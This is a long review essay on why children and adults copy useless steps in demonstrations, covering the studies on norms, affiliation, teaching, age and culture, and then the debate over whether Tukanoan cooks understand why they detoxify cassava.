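Keupp and colleagues had also encouraged the children to correct the puppet, which made deliberate mistakes in some warm-up games. That probably raised the number of protests, but it doesn't explain why almost all of them were about the missing step.

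Causal confusion can't easily explain the protests or the copying on the second turn, since the children had just heard the bell ring without the clock hand. They did copy less than before, so a few may have learned from the puppet that the step was useless. Keupp and colleagues consider whether the children instead believed in some hidden or magical effect, but there is no independent evidence for this.

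### Does the step become a goal in itself?

The puppet studies are good evidence that children can quickly start treating a step as required, whether or not it is needed for the result. Nobody told the children in the bell game that the clock hand mattered. They saw it turned twice, and many then insisted that somebody else turn it, even after the bell had rung. Keupp and colleagues call this readiness to see rules "promiscuous normativity".

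But the children required the step as part of a particular game. A footballer who would never pick up the ball during a match will carry it to the car afterwards. Similarly, a child who insists on the clock hand in daxing may not care about clock hands anywhere else. The children's insistence is therefore weak evidence that they wanted the step for its own sake.

The experiments also don't show children coming to treat a useful step as an end in itself, because the clock hand never did anything and the children could see this from the beginning. To test for this, a researcher would have to teach children a step that works, visibly remove the need for it, and see whether they still demanded it. It would also help to test the children again a few weeks later. Keupp and colleagues tested everything within one session, so the rule may have lasted no longer than the game.

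It is also unclear how much the belief in a rule caused the copying. About half of the children never clearly protested, yet all of them copied. The word "daxing" increased protests but had no significant effect on copying, which was already so common that it had little room to increase. Hoehl and colleagues cite several other studies in which children copied more when the adult presented the actions as a convention. This suggests that rules contribute to copying, but children clearly copy without them too.

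Even when children see the step as a rule, they don't treat it as absolute. They copy it less, and criticise others less for skipping it, when doing it destroys something valuable that belongs to the experimenter.

### Copying someone to be like them

In a 2011 study by Nielsen and Blank, children watched two adults get a reward out of a container. One adult added unnecessary steps and the other did not. One of them then left the room, and the other handed the container to the child. Hoehl and colleagues report that the children used the unnecessary steps if the adult who had used them was still there, and left them out if that adult had gone.

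Causal confusion doesn't easily explain this, because the children had seen both methods work. A general rule about the container doesn't explain it very well either, since the rule would still hold after the adult had left. The simplest explanation is that the children wanted to get on with whoever was with them, or at least not contradict them.

In 2012, Over and Carpenter based a broader explanation on such motives. A child who watches an adult may want to learn how to do something, or may want to show that they are like the adult. Children who mainly want to learn can be selective about what they copy. If they mainly want to affiliate, copying a useless step works as well as copying a useful one, and perhaps better, because the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

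Gellén and Buttelmann saw signs of such a motive in very young children. They gave the same imitation task to children between 14 months and three years old. The youngest copied selectively, depending on whether the adult had chosen an odd method freely or had been forced to use it. Older children copied at high rates either way, and looked at the adult while copying or just afterwards. Gellén and Buttelmann think these children were checking that the adult had noticed.

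If overimitation depends on social motivation, children who pay less attention to social cues, as many autistic children do, should do less of it. Vivanti and others found in 2017 that autistic preschoolers overimitated less than other children. The other children looked more at the demonstrator's face when she did something pointless, but the autistic children did not. Marsh and others also found less overimitation among autistic children, but two studies by Nielsen and others found no difference. The studies used different procedures and included children with different levels of difficulty, so the evidence supports a social motive only weakly.

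Affiliation doesn't explain the protests. A child who wants to be like the experimenter has no obvious reason to make a puppet be like her too. Hoehl and colleagues argue that enforcing the experimenter's way of doing things to please her makes sense only if the child thinks she wants everyone to do it that way, and a child who thinks so already believes in something like a rule. The experimenter in the bell game was also looking away while the puppet played.

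A second problem is that people copy demonstrators they have little reason to feel close to. In the real-world experiment by Whiten and colleagues, children and adults copied the useless steps of a stranger who did not interact with them directly. The children in *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* copied antisocial and prosocial models equally at first, and preferred the prosocial ones only once they knew there was more than one way to do the task. Perhaps liking somebody matters mainly when a child has to choose between methods, as the children in Nielsen and Blank's experiment did.

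### A lesson or a ritual

Csibra and Gergely's theory of natural pedagogy offers another explanation. It holds that when an adult looks a child in the eye and speaks to them before doing something, the child assumes the adult is passing on useful general knowledge. The child would then copy even a step with no obvious purpose, because the adult seems to think it is worth showing.

Teaching does affect what children copy. The full title of Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues' *Children’s Imitation of Causal Action Sequences* (2011) gives its main finding, that "statistical and pedagogical evidence" both influence imitation. Similarly, 14-month-olds are more likely to switch on a lamp with their heads if the adult who does so has addressed them directly. (In that experiment the friendly adult also sat at a different distance from the infants, which muddies the comparison.)

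But children overimitate even when nobody seems to be teaching them. In the 2014 experiment with two adults, some children watched the useless steps performed by an adult who had played with them and who spoke to them during the demonstration. Others watched a stranger perform the same steps without ever looking at them or speaking to them. Both groups copied about equally. In another study, four-year-olds watched one adult teach a useless step to another adult, and copied it regardless of which adult stayed in the room.

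Adults don't need a serious, teacherly manner to get children to copy useless steps, and it may even be a disadvantage when children pass the steps on. *When the Transmission of Culture Is Child's Play* started from the observation that children don't readily copy useless steps from other children. It proposed that the solemn adult demonstration at the start of each chain of children might be the reason. Hoehl and colleagues report that children passed the steps along more faithfully when the adult had introduced them playfully.

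Communication seems to matter more for getting children to drop a useless step than for getting them to copy it, since they can evidently pick one up from anyone. In the 2014 experiment, children adopted the short way when the second adult spoke to them while showing it, whether or not the first adult had been friendly. They stuck with the long way when a friendly adult had taught it to them and a silent stranger then showed them the short one.

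The ritual explanation does not require a teacher. Herrmann, Legare and others proposed in 2013 that people who see an action look for either a physical reason or a conventional one. Repetition, redundant steps and the lack of a visible result encourage them to look for a convention. In 2015, Legare and others treated rituals as a kind of conventional behaviour with distinctly social functions. A child therefore has more reason to think a step belongs to a ritual when it looks more pointless.

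Watson-Jones and others tested part of this in 2014 by varying whether the demonstration left the objects changed. Preschoolers copied more faithfully when the objects ended up as they began. If the aunt unscrews the lid, taps the jar and screws the lid back on, for example, her nephew can't explain her actions by their result, because nothing has changed.

Nielsen, Kapitány and Elkins found in 2015 that children also copy steps an adult performs *after* getting the reward. This is hard to explain by causal encoding, since the steps come too late to have caused anything. The copying of wrist-twirling and finger-tracing in Clay and Tennie's study is also easier to explain if the children treated the gestures as a ritual.

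However, these results fit the norm explanation equally well. Hoehl and colleagues conclude that seeing an action as a ritual means seeing it as subject to a conventional norm, and that seems right. The ritual studies are most useful for identifying what makes children suspect a norm.

Rituals might still differ from looser rules in how much the details matter. A prayer may require a fixed number of repetitions in a fixed order, while a household rule might require only wiping the table. Most experiments can't detect this difference. Marin, Richert and Fong (2026), in *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children’s overimitation*, point out that the usual scoring treats one tap, three taps and five taps as the same, and often ignores the order of the steps. Keupp and colleagues, for example, counted a child who knocked with a brush as having copied an adult who brushed.

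### Can one explanation cover everything?

For each explanation, the table shows whether we would expect children to copy if that explanation alone were true. The last row is about objecting instead of copying. Rituals come under "It is the rule".

| Situation | It seems to work | It is the rule | To be like the adult | It is a lesson | What children did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The step is on a separate object and the child is alone | No | Yes | Perhaps | Yes | Mostly left it out |
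| The step is on a separate object and an adult is present | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Copied |
| The demonstrator is a stranger who ignores the child | Yes | Yes | No | No | Copied |
| A puppet succeeds without the step: does the child object? | No | Yes | No | Perhaps | About half did |

None of the four explanations fits everything children did. The rule explanation comes closest, but it doesn't account for why children would forget about rules when alone with a two-part object.

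Hoehl and colleagues combine the explanations by asking how strongly the child wants to go along with the demonstrator and whether the child is concentrating on learning how to get the reward. They think children in these experiments want, by default, to follow what they take to be the rules and to get on with the adult.

Children should copy little if something removes that wish, such as a step that harms somebody. Strong social pressure, such as an adult staying in the room or saying that this is how one does it, should make them copy even steps that touch nothing. Between these extremes, copying should depend on what the child is concentrating on. Children who are trying to learn the method should leave out steps that can't plausibly help, while children in a playful setting should copy a lot, even when alone.

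This largely reconciles the results from the Igloo and the bell game. Children with the Igloo were alone and had just practised spotting silly steps, so they ignored the separate half. Children in the bell game had an adult in the room and, in some cases, a special name for the activity, so they turned a clock hand that touched nothing.

Schleihauf and others provided good evidence in 2018 that a child's focus affects whether they copy useless steps. When five-year-olds first saw an adult get a reward the short way, none of them used the useless steps. After a second adult demonstrated the long way, a few children adopted some of its steps, but the group as a whole performed them no more often than children who had seen no demonstration. When the long way came first, children copied it, although they were alone and could see the reward the whole time. A child who has learned the short way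 seems to treat the task as already solved, while a child who first sees a string of odd actions may conclude that the task is to perform them.

The evidence is less consistent on whether children's own discoveries protect them in the same way. Wood, Kendal and Flynn found in 2013 that five-year-olds who had explored a box for themselves were less likely to adopt useless steps later than children who had watched a puppet open it. But Nielsen and Tomaselli found in 2010 that children who had discovered an efficient method switched to a more complicated one after seeing an adult use it. Marin and colleagues see considerable evidence that familiarity with an object doesn't eliminate overimitation.

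The combined explanation is plausible but very flexible. We can suppose that children who copy felt pressure and that those who don't were concentrating on the reward. Hoehl and colleagues do make some testable predictions, though. For example, they predict that adding social pressure should make children copy the useless step on the separated Igloo, and that children should copy little from someone they dislike, whatever the situation.

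Children copied antisocial and prosocial models equally, which counts against the prediction about dislike, unless they didn't much mind the antisocial model. This result fits better with the idea that children copy more or less anyone until they know they have a choice. To settle this, researchers would need to measure how a child feels about the demonstrator separately from how much the child copies. Marin and colleagues note that experimenters differ considerably in how much they play and chat with children beforehand, and that their papers rarely describe it.

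## Does overimitation vary with age, culture and cost?

Overimitation varies with age and culture, and in some experiments with its cost. Toddlers copy few useless steps, but most children in the societies studied copy many by four or five. Adults usually copy at least as much as children, but in one Peruvian community they copied less than anyone else in the study. Children sometimes miss a better reward by following an adult too closely, though the useless steps may not be the reason they miss it.

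### Toddlers skip most useless steps

Dragon and Poulin-Dubois (2025), in *I wanna be like you*, showed 73 toddlers aged 16 to 21 months three boxes with toys inside. An experimenter opened each box twice, using two necessary actions and a useless one, such as tapping the lid, and then handed it to the toddler. The toddlers copied the necessary actions 89% of the time and the useless ones 16% of the time, and 41% of the toddlers copied at least one useless action.

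These figures depend on the scoring. Dragon and Poulin-Dubois treated the scores of the few toddlers who copied on the third box as statistical outliers and discarded them. With those scores included, 44% of the toddlers copied something. Under a looser rule, which also counted near misses and actions performed after finding the toy, the figure was 71%. Some of this tapping may not have been copying, because all the toddlers saw a demonstration and there is no baseline for how often they would tap the boxes without one.

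Two-year-olds also copied few useless actions. McGuigan and Whiten (2009), in *Emulation and "overemulation" in the social learning*, showed children of 23 and 30 months how to use a tool to get a reward out of a puzzle box. The younger group copied 16% of the useless actions and the older group 18%, according to Dragon and Poulin-Dubois.

In McGuigan and Whiten's study, toddlers mostly left out the useless steps on both a clear box and an opaque one. Recognizing that the steps were useless can't explain why they skipped them on the opaque box, where they couldn't see what the steps did. They may have cared mainly about the reward, or they may not have remembered the whole routine.

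In the same researchers' earlier studies, three- and five-year-olds copied both useful and useless steps. The rise seems to continue after age five. Among the 94 five- to eight-year-olds in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, the older children copied more. Whiten and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which adults copied more useless actions than children did.

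### Do older children copy more, or remember more?

Speidel, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) object in *Optimizing imitation* that most comparisons between ages also measure memory. Useless steps make a routine longer, and young children have more trouble with long routines. If the aunt taps the lid, turns the jar round and blows on it before unscrewing the lid, a three-year-old has four steps to remember, and he is least likely to forget the unscrewing, which gets him the beans.

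Several experiments support this objection. In a 2011 experiment described by Speidel and colleagues, Simpson and Riggs made some children wait before their turn. After the delay, children were more likely to leave out the useless action than the useful one most closely tied to the reward. In 2014, Subiaul and Schilder had three- and four-year-olds touch pictures on a screen in a set order, after an adult had tapped one picture twice for no reason. The children were more likely to copy both the order and the extra tap with two pictures than with three. In a 2015 experiment by Howard and others, even 19-month-olds copied 57% of irrelevant actions. Dragon and Poulin-Dubois say that experiment used simpler tasks than theirs.

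To separate the two, Speidel and colleagues built a box with a clear cover and a felt star inside, and used a four-step routine in two versions. The first two steps unlocked the star's compartment in one version but were useless in the other, where the compartment was never locked. The third step in both versions was to move the compartment with a stick, which worked but was less efficient than using a hand. Children aged two and a half to five watched a video of an adult doing the routine, then had a turn.

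Older children copied more of the steps than younger children, both when the first two steps were necessary and when they were useless. The gap between the age groups was similar in the two versions, and the children copied about as much on average in each. Much of the rise in overimitation with age may therefore come from children getting better at reproducing any sequence of four steps.

The comparison is not conclusive, because Speidel and colleagues tested the two versions on different children, in different places and years. Memory also explains only a child's ability to repeat a useless step, not his reason for repeating it.

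In a third experiment, 43 children first watched an adult pull the compartment open by hand, and almost all of them then did the same. Next they watched the long routine on the same box. Many switched to it, older children more than younger ones, although they had just got the star out by hand. Older children may have remembered the long routine better, but they also had to be willing to use it.

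### Is overimitation a universal human trait?

Nielsen and Tomaselli (2010), in *Overimitation in Kalahari Bushman children and the origins of human cultural cognition*, found that Bushman children copied useless actions no less than city children did. They had expected these descendants of hunter-gatherers to copy less, because Bushman parents seldom teach their children how to use objects. Sixteen children aged two to six, from Brisbane and two remote Kalahari communities, watched an adult open three boxes, each time adding a useless action such as wiping a stick across the top. The Brisbane children copied the useless action on an average of 2.5 boxes out of three, and the Kalahari children on 2.9.

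A second experiment, with 62 Bushman children aged two to 13 in a South African settlement, gave much the same result. It made no difference whether the demonstrator was a local or a visitor. The children aged six and over copied on every box, slightly more than the younger ones, although Nielsen and Tomaselli write in their abstract that age made no difference.

The boxes were opaque, so some children may have suspected that the wiping did something. This is less likely to explain the behavior of the ten children in the second experiment who had already worked out how to open every box by hand but still copied every useless action.

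Nielsen and Tomaselli studied Bushman communities and suggested that overimitation may be universal. Berl and Hewlett (2015), in *Cultural Variation in the Use of Overimitation by the Aka and Ngandu*, thought it was too early to say so because those communities had been in close contact with Western society for decades. In the Central African Republic, they tested the Aka, who hunt and gather in the rainforest, and their farming neighbours, the Ngandu.

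Berl and Hewlett had 19 Aka children, 20 Ngandu children and 10 Aka adults watch a man from their own community take bubble gum out of a clear box three times. Each time he used six steps, four of them useless. The researchers then calculated the percentage of learners who got the gum by emulating, which meant copying none of the useless steps, out of all those who got it. They compared this with British results from similar boxes, including those from McGuigan and Whiten's study of toddlers.

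| Group | Age | Emulated | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| British toddlers | 23 months | 67% | 38–88% |
| British toddlers | 30 months | 50% | 25–75% |
| British children | 3 years | 0% | 0–21% |
| British children | 5 years | 0% | 0–21% |
| Ngandu children | 4–7 years | 15% | 2–45% |
| Aka children | 4–7 years | 60% | 32–84% |
| Aka adults | Over 20 | 11% | 0–48% |

The Aka children differ clearly from British children of the same age. The British studies classed each child by the approach the child mainly used, while Berl and Hewlett counted an Aka child as an imitator if the child copied even one useless step. Most of the Aka children still counted as emulators under this stricter standard.

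Six of the 15 Aka children who got the gum copied at least one useless step, so *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* goes too far in describing overimitation as nearly absent among them. The contrast with the Ngandu also depends on the measure. A smaller share of the Aka children's pokes than of the Ngandu children's went into the useless hole, but the two groups of children did not differ significantly in how many useless actions they performed.

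Berl and Hewlett offer two explanations. The Aka value equality and personal autonomy, so an Aka child may feel little pressure to do things an adult's way. Aka children may also grow up with objects whose workings are fairly easy to see, whereas British children are surrounded by gadgets that are easier to learn to use by copying an adult's every move. Neither explanation fits the Aka adults very well, because nearly all of them copied even though they belong to the same egalitarian society and presumably grew up with similar objects.

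Berl and Hewlett also found by accident that the choice of demonstrator can affect who takes part. They had first trained a Ngandu man to demonstrate for the Aka, but many Aka children, especially girls, declined to participate out of deference to him. An experiment that used an outsider and tested only the children who agreed to take part might have produced different results.

Kline, Gervais and colleagues (2020), in *Irrelevant-action imitation is short-term and contextual*, tested 86 people in Yasawa, Fiji, and 95 in Huatasani, Peru, about half of them adults. Everyone watched a video of someone opening a puzzle box. In Fiji, copying of useless steps rose through childhood and levelled off in adulthood, as expected from most earlier studies. In Peru, it followed a curve instead of rising steadily, and the adults copied less than any other group at either site. Among the Aka, by contrast,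 adults copied more than children. Growing up therefore can't by itself explain the rise with age.

Kline and colleagues gave people the box again a month later. At both sites and at every age, people performed fewer useless actions than before, but they kept up the useful ones and were just as good at opening the box. They may have dropped the actions they no longer thought they needed, or forgotten the useless ones before the useful ones, as the children in Simpson and Riggs's experiment seem to have done. Most overimitation experiments end within the hour, so they provide little evidence about whether a useless action would last.

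The tasks differ too much for us to rank societies by their scores. Nielsen and Tomaselli used three opaque boxes with one useless action each, Berl and Hewlett used a clear box with four, and Kline and colleagues used a video. Comparing societies within one study is safer. The best evidence for a cultural difference is that Aka and Ngandu children scored differently on the same box, but it comes from only 28 children who got the gum.

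### What if copying costs the child a reward?

In most experiments, copying a useless step loses the child only a few seconds. Nielsen, Grant and Tomaselli (2022), in *The cost–benefit trade-off in young children's overimitation behaviour*, tried to make copying more disadvantageous. They used a box with two compartments and a sliding rod that unlocked one compartment as it locked the other. The experimenter tapped a cube on the lid three times, pushed the rod across with a stick and opened the unlocked compartment. While the child watched, she then put one toy in the compartment she had opened and two in the other.

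The final sample was 87 Australian and Bushman children aged three to six, who each had two turns. A child who copied exactly both times would win two toys, while one who pushed the rod the other way both times would win four. On average, children who had seen six taps tapped 5.5 times and won 2.2 toys, while children who had seen no demonstration won 1.6. The difference was not statistically significant, and Nielsen and colleagues conclude that overimitation was less of a disadvantage here than people commonly assume.

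Children who copied the adult won no fewer toys than children who worked it out alone, but they missed nearly half the toys they could have won. They missed them because they pushed the rod, which was the useful step, the same way the adult had. The tapping doesn't explain the loss, since a third group saw the same demonstration without it and won about the same number. The experiment is therefore better evidence that children copy useful steps too literally than that they will give up toys to copy useless ones.

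Children do switch to another method when they can see that it brings a better reward. Nielsen and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Burdett and others, in which three- to five-year-olds watched videos of other children opening a puzzle box. Most of the children in the videos used a method that gave them plain black stickers, and a minority used one that gave them colourful animal stickers. Viewers who knew what was in the box chose the animal stickers, and those who didn't followed the majority. All of these viewers had been shown a method that led to the better prize, however, whereas the children with the sliding rod had to think of one themselves.

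Rewards may also explain the conflicting results described earlier. The five-year-olds in Schleihauf and others' 2018 study mostly stuck to the short method after learning it first, but the children in Speidel and colleagues' study switched to the long one. Speidel and colleagues point out that the children in the 2018 study could keep the ball they retrieved, so they had something to lose by using a slower method. The children in their own study got stickers whether or not they found the star. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments also differed in the children's ages and in whether they used a video.

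Adults do not reliably overimitate less than children. Flynn and Smith (2012), in *Investigating the Mechanisms of Cultural Acquisition*, found that adults overimitated even under time pressure with money at stake. But fewer than half did so when they believed the demonstrator was another participant.

### Strangers at the zoo

People who know they are in an experiment may copy because they think the experimenter wants them to. To avoid this, Whiten and colleagues put a transparent puzzle box among the games for visitors at Edinburgh Zoo. When a visitor came close, a researcher posing as another visitor slid out the bolt, struck a stick several times against the false ceiling under the top hole, then opened the front door and took out a laminated note. She laughed at it, put it back and moved on.

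Of the 100 people who saw the demonstration and then got the note out themselves, 84 copied some or all of the useless actions. Only 18 of 121 visitors who had seen no demonstration did anything similar. Most of the copiers also removed the bolt the way the researcher had, by pushing or by dragging it.

The visitors ranged from four-year-olds to people in their sixties, and Whiten and colleagues found no significant difference between younger children, older children and adults. The typical person in each group had the highest possible score, so an increase with age would have been hard to detect.

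The researchers did not assign adults to the two groups fully at random. Some adults became controls because they reached the box before the researcher could begin, and they may have been more confident with puzzles. The researchers also left out anyone who failed to get the note. Neither problem could plausibly explain the gap between 84% and 15%.

Adults at the zoo copied someone they took for an ordinary visitor, while most of Flynn and Smith's adults did not copy a supposed fellow participant. Perhaps people in a laboratory assume that the experimenter knows the proper method and that other participants don't. A zoo has no obvious expert, so visitors may have copied the woman with the stick because she had opened the box.

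### Do two demonstrators make a difference?

If children copy partly because they think a step is a convention, seeing two people perform it together might make them copy more. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* reports a test of this with 101 children aged three to six in Vienna and Budapest. Either one adult or a pair opened a large wooden box, needlessly touching its top with a T-shaped stick along the way. Children who had watched a pair then worked the box with one of the adults, while the others worked it alone.

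Of the children who had watched one adult, 58% copied the useless touch, compared with 49% of those who had watched two. The difference was not significant, and the researchers had predicted the opposite. Having both adults hold the stick at once made no significant difference either.

The pair may not have looked much like a team, since they avoided looking at each other and only one of them took out the prize. The adult partner also waited for the child to start the useless step, which some children may have read as a hint to skip it. The box was opaque, so the experiment doesn't test overimitation in the strict sense, but it suggests that simply adding a second demonstrator has no large effect.

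### How general and how selective is it?

Some people copied useless steps in every society described here, so overimitation is not unique to Western children, but its frequency varied widely. In tests with similar transparent boxes, the share of children who copied ranged from 40% of the successful Aka children to all of the British five-year-olds. The rate rose with age in some places and fell in others.

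People also copy selectively, but their choices depend mostly on things other than whether a step works. They copy less when they doubt that the demonstrator knows better or have seen a more rewarding method, and they drop some of the useless steps after a month.

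## Do people know why their food traditions work?

People usually know some of the reasons for a food tradition but not others. The Tukanoans, an indigenous people of the Colombian Amazon, spend days turning poisonous cassava roots into bread. They had no traditional knowledge of the chemistry, but they could tell that most of the work made the root less bitter and stopped it from making them ill straight away. Late in the process, the cook leaves the grated root to sit for two days. Joseph Henrich thinks people do this because they trust tradition, while two of his critics think they do it because it makes better bread.

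To judge between them, we need to know what the cook can taste, how much work each step takes, and what would happen if she skipped it.

### How a cassava root releases cyanide

Cassava, also called manioc, stores the ingredients of its poison separately. A compound called linamarin sits inside the root's cells, and an enzyme that breaks it down, linamarase, sits in the cell walls. Grating or chewing the root brings them together. According to McKey, Cavagnaro and colleagues (2010), in *Chemical ecology in coupled human and natural systems*, the enzyme turns linamarin into acetone cyanohydrin, which then breaks down into acetone and hydrogen cyanide. (A second compound, lotaustralin, behaves in much the same way, but *Processing techniques to reduce toxicity and antinutrients of cassava* puts it at only about 5% of the total.)

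All cassava contains some of this poison, but a kilogram of fresh root can release less than 10 mg of cyanide in some varieties and more than 500 mg in others. Researchers generally call a variety "sweet" below about 100 mg and "bitter" above it. Sweet roots are safe to eat after ordinary boiling or roasting.

Boiling a whole bitter root doesn't make it safe, because the heat destroys the enzyme and leaves the linamarin intact. Gut bacteria have similar enzymes, so they can release the cyanide after the meal. A cook therefore has to release the cyanide before anyone eats the root. Every effective treatment breaks up the cells, either by grating the root or by soaking it until microbes soften it. The cyanide is then fairly easy to remove, since it dissolves in water and evaporates.

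### From root to bread

Henrich describes the Tukanoan method in the chapter that the University of Notre Dame reprints in part. The last column of this table adds the chemistry.

| Step | What the cook does | Effect on the cyanide |
|---|---|---|
| Scraping and grating | Reduces the root to pulp | Mixes linamarin with its enzyme |
| Washing | Separates the pulp into liquid, starch and fibre | Carries dissolved cyanide off in the liquid |
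| Boiling | Boils the liquid to make a drink | Drives cyanide out of the liquid |
| Resting | Leaves the starch and fibre for two days | Gives the enzyme more time to work |
| Baking | Bakes the starch and fibre into a kind of bread | Drives off more cyanide |

The cook boils only the liquid. If she boiled the starch and fibre too, she would destroy the enzyme, and resting them afterwards would probably do much less good.

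Darna Dufour, who has done most of the primary research on Tukanoan cassava, and her colleagues measured the cyanide at successive stages of processing and found that it fell at each one. McKey and colleagues cite Dufour for the finding that Amazonian methods typically remove 97–99% of the cyanide. That would leave 5 to 15 mg of every 500 mg that a very bitter root could release.

Trials of other cassava products suggest that resting helps remove cyanide. In *On station trials to investigate options* (Bainbridge, 1997), the bitter roots averaged 562 mg of cyanide per kilogram of dry weight, and the three best treatments always brought this below 50 mg. All three involved grating the root and then letting it stand or ferment before roasting or drying it. Bainbridge says the waiting time helps the enzyme, but that the size of the pieces and the drying temperature also matter, so we can't tell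 from these trials how much cyanide resting removes from Tukanoan bread.

Cooks probably remove most of the cyanide early on. FAO's *Toxic substances and antinutritional factors* reports that when cassava was made into another food, fufu, three days of soaking removed about 83% of the cyanide, and about 2% was left by the time the flour and water were ready to cook. Fufu is made by soaking the cassava instead of grating it, so probably only the general pattern applies to the Tukanoans.

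### What could a cook learn from experience?

Eating a little cyanide from cassava every day for years can cause goitre (a swollen neck), nerve damage or paralysis of the legs. Henrich argues that a Tukanoan girl learning to make bread would rarely see anyone with these illnesses, because the way her community prepares cassava prevents them. Even if she did, she would struggle to identify cassava as the cause, since most people around her had eaten it for years without obvious harm.

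Tukanoan women spend about a quarter of their day detoxifying cassava, so they have good reason to look for a shortcut. Henrich imagines a mother who concludes that the procedure is meant to remove the bitter taste. She leaves out some of the more tedious steps and finds that the food still isn't bitter. Nobody vomits or has stomach trouble, and she has more time for her children, but years or decades later her family begins to fall ill.

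The mother reasoned sensibly, but a neighbour who trusted the tradition would have done better. Henrich concludes that natural selection favoured people who often trusted inherited practices over their own experience. He thinks the practices improved because people tended to learn from healthier and more successful members of the community, without knowing which habits had made those members healthy.

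Copying a healthy family solves part of the problem, since the learner doesn't have to trace anyone's illness to cassava. But this works only if families prepare their cassava differently and the difference shows in their health. If the harm takes decades to appear and looks like other illnesses, it is a weak signal for imitators too.

The mother in Henrich's story is imaginary, and the health of real Tukanoans may depend less on resting the cassava than the story suggests. McKey and colleagues point out that many African methods remove about as much cyanide as Amazonian ones, and that researchers have found some residue in cassava foods from both continents. Yet chronic poisoning, a serious problem in parts of Africa, is virtually unknown in Amazonia.

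They suggest that fish may explain part of the difference. The body can convert cyanide into thiocyanate, which is less toxic, but it needs sulphur to do so, and fish is rich in amino acids that supply it. Fish also provides iodine, which helps prevent goitre. This explanation is also unconfirmed, because McKey and colleagues found no South American studies that measured cyanide or its breakdown products in people's blood or urine.

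If fish does protect people, a family that ate plenty of it might skip the resting step for years and stay well. The step would still be causally opaque, but people would benefit much less from trusting tradition than Henrich supposes.

### Does resting simply make better bread?

In *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, Mercier and Morin argue that cassava is a poor example of blind copying. They accept that one person would struggle to invent the treatment, and that culture is valuable because it passes such techniques on. They doubt only that people follow the technique on faith.

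One of Mercier and Morin's objections is that the laborious steps have effects anyone would notice, since they make the food less bitter and prevent sudden, violent sickness. Letting the food rest has no such obvious effect on health, but it takes hardly any work. When they emailed Dufour about it, she replied that the last steps are "costly in time, but not effort".

The story of the busy mother has a serious problem. If she stopped resting her cassava, she would have bread two days sooner but hardly any more time for her children. Grating and washing take hours of work, but she would probably notice the difference in the food if she skipped them.

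Their other objection is about taste. Dufour told them that the delay improves fermentation and makes the bread taste more like sourdough. It also gives the bread a more bread-like texture, which the Tukanoans prefer. People often commented on how well a woman made her bread, so a cook who skipped the resting step might get complaints at the next meal, long before anyone fell ill.

(Mercier and Morin describe the cassava as resting *after* boiling, which doesn't match Henrich's account. Their points about effort and taste don't depend on the order.)

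The objection about effort depends on what happens when someone only boils bitter cassava, and the sources disagree about this. Henrich writes that boiling removes or reduces the bitter taste and prevents the immediate symptoms. If so, a woman could skip nearly all the work and get food that seemed fine, which means the laborious steps would have a hidden benefit. But McKey and colleagues write that simple cooking does not reduce the risk of poisoning, in which case she could discover her mistake within hours.

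Measurements on sweet cassava don't resolve this. In FAO's figures, 20 minutes of boiling removed about 88% of the cyanide from sweet roots, but those roots contained only 11 mg per kilogram before boiling. Somebody would need to boil very bitter roots, measure the remaining cyanide and find out how the roots tasted.

Even if boiling did remove the bitterness, the woman would end up with boiled cassava, not bread. The raw roots also spoil quickly after harvest, whereas flour and bread keep. McKey and colleagues note that people can make both from sweet cassava, and that detoxifying bitter cassava takes no extra work for someone who is already making a storable food. A cook could therefore have a good reason to grate her roots even if they contained too little poison to matter.

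Bitterness in a raw cassava root is a useful warning of cyanide. *Bitter taste in cassava roots correlates with cyanogenic glucoside levels* describes a study of 492 roots and 28 farmers outside Amazonia, who predicted the taste of the varieties they grew. Roots from the varieties they called "cool" averaged only 29 mg of cyanide per kilogram, but the most poisonous had 123 mg.

Taste may be less reliable once the cook has grated the root. Human bitter-taste receptors respond to a family of compounds that includes linamarin. As the enzyme breaks down linamarin, the bitterness may fade before all the cyanide has gone. If so, taste gives a cook a good reason to grate her cassava, but she can't use it to judge when the bread is completely safe, and Henrich would be right on that narrower point.

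### What if the taste is acquired?

Dufour also told Mercier and Morin that the Tukanoans have "a strong cultural preference for that taste". Everyone probably dislikes the bitterness of untreated cassava, but people learn to love some foods that outsiders find revolting. Mercier and Morin give the examples of époisses, a pungent French cheese, and nattō, a Japanese dish of fermented soybeans.

If Tukanoans like the bread because they grew up with it, that preference can't explain why earlier generations started resting cassava. The custom might have spread through conformist bias, and the preference might have followed. Mercier and Morin accept that they can't rule this out.

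They propose a test in which people from various cultures taste bread made from rested and unrested cassava, to see whether they reliably prefer the rested kind. If they do, taste could explain how the practice began as well as why it continues. If only people who grew up with the bread prefer it, taste could still explain why the practice continues, but probably not how it began.

People raised on sourdough might prefer the rested bread for the same reason as the Tukanoans, so the tasters should include people who rarely eat fermented food. Both breads should also be made from sweet cassava, so that the unrested one is safe.

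Even if the test showed that the taste was entirely acquired, today's cooks wouldn't necessarily be acting on faith. A woman who rests her cassava because her family likes sour bread is using her own judgement about bread, even though her upbringing shaped it.

Henrich gives the example of chilli peppers. Chilli causes a burning pain, and babies dislike it. In the highlands of Mexico, children gradually come to enjoy it without anyone forcing them, because they want to be like the people they admire. As adults, they put it in their food because they like it.

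Henrich thinks that chilli and other spices also protect people from germs in food. He relies on two biologists, Jennifer Billing and Paul Sherman, who collected 4,578 traditional recipes from around the world. They found that people in hotter climates used more spices, especially those that kill bacteria most effectively. (Many spices also grow better in hot places, which might explain part of the pattern.)

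If Henrich is right, people who love spicy food protect their families without meaning to. They don't have to overrule their own judgement, as the imaginary mother's trusting neighbour does, because culture has changed what they enjoy. An acquired taste for sour bread would fit Henrich's broader theory, in which people can inherit preferences as well as practices. But it would count against his narrower claim that cassava cooks need faith to continue the practice.

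### What do growers know about their plants?

In a comment on Benquo's *Reason isn't magic* (2019), a blog post about the cassava debate, a reader called DirectedEvolution gives two more reasons to doubt that people copied cassava practices blindly. The reader asks how Amazonian peoples could have bred cassava for thousands of years without knowing which qualities they were breeding for. The reader also points to an outbreak of cassava poisoning in which symptoms began four to six hours after the meal, soon enough for people to suspect the food.

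The point about symptoms doesn't address Henrich's main argument, which is about slow poisoning. Mercier gave the same reply when a reader of his article raised a case of cassava poisoning.

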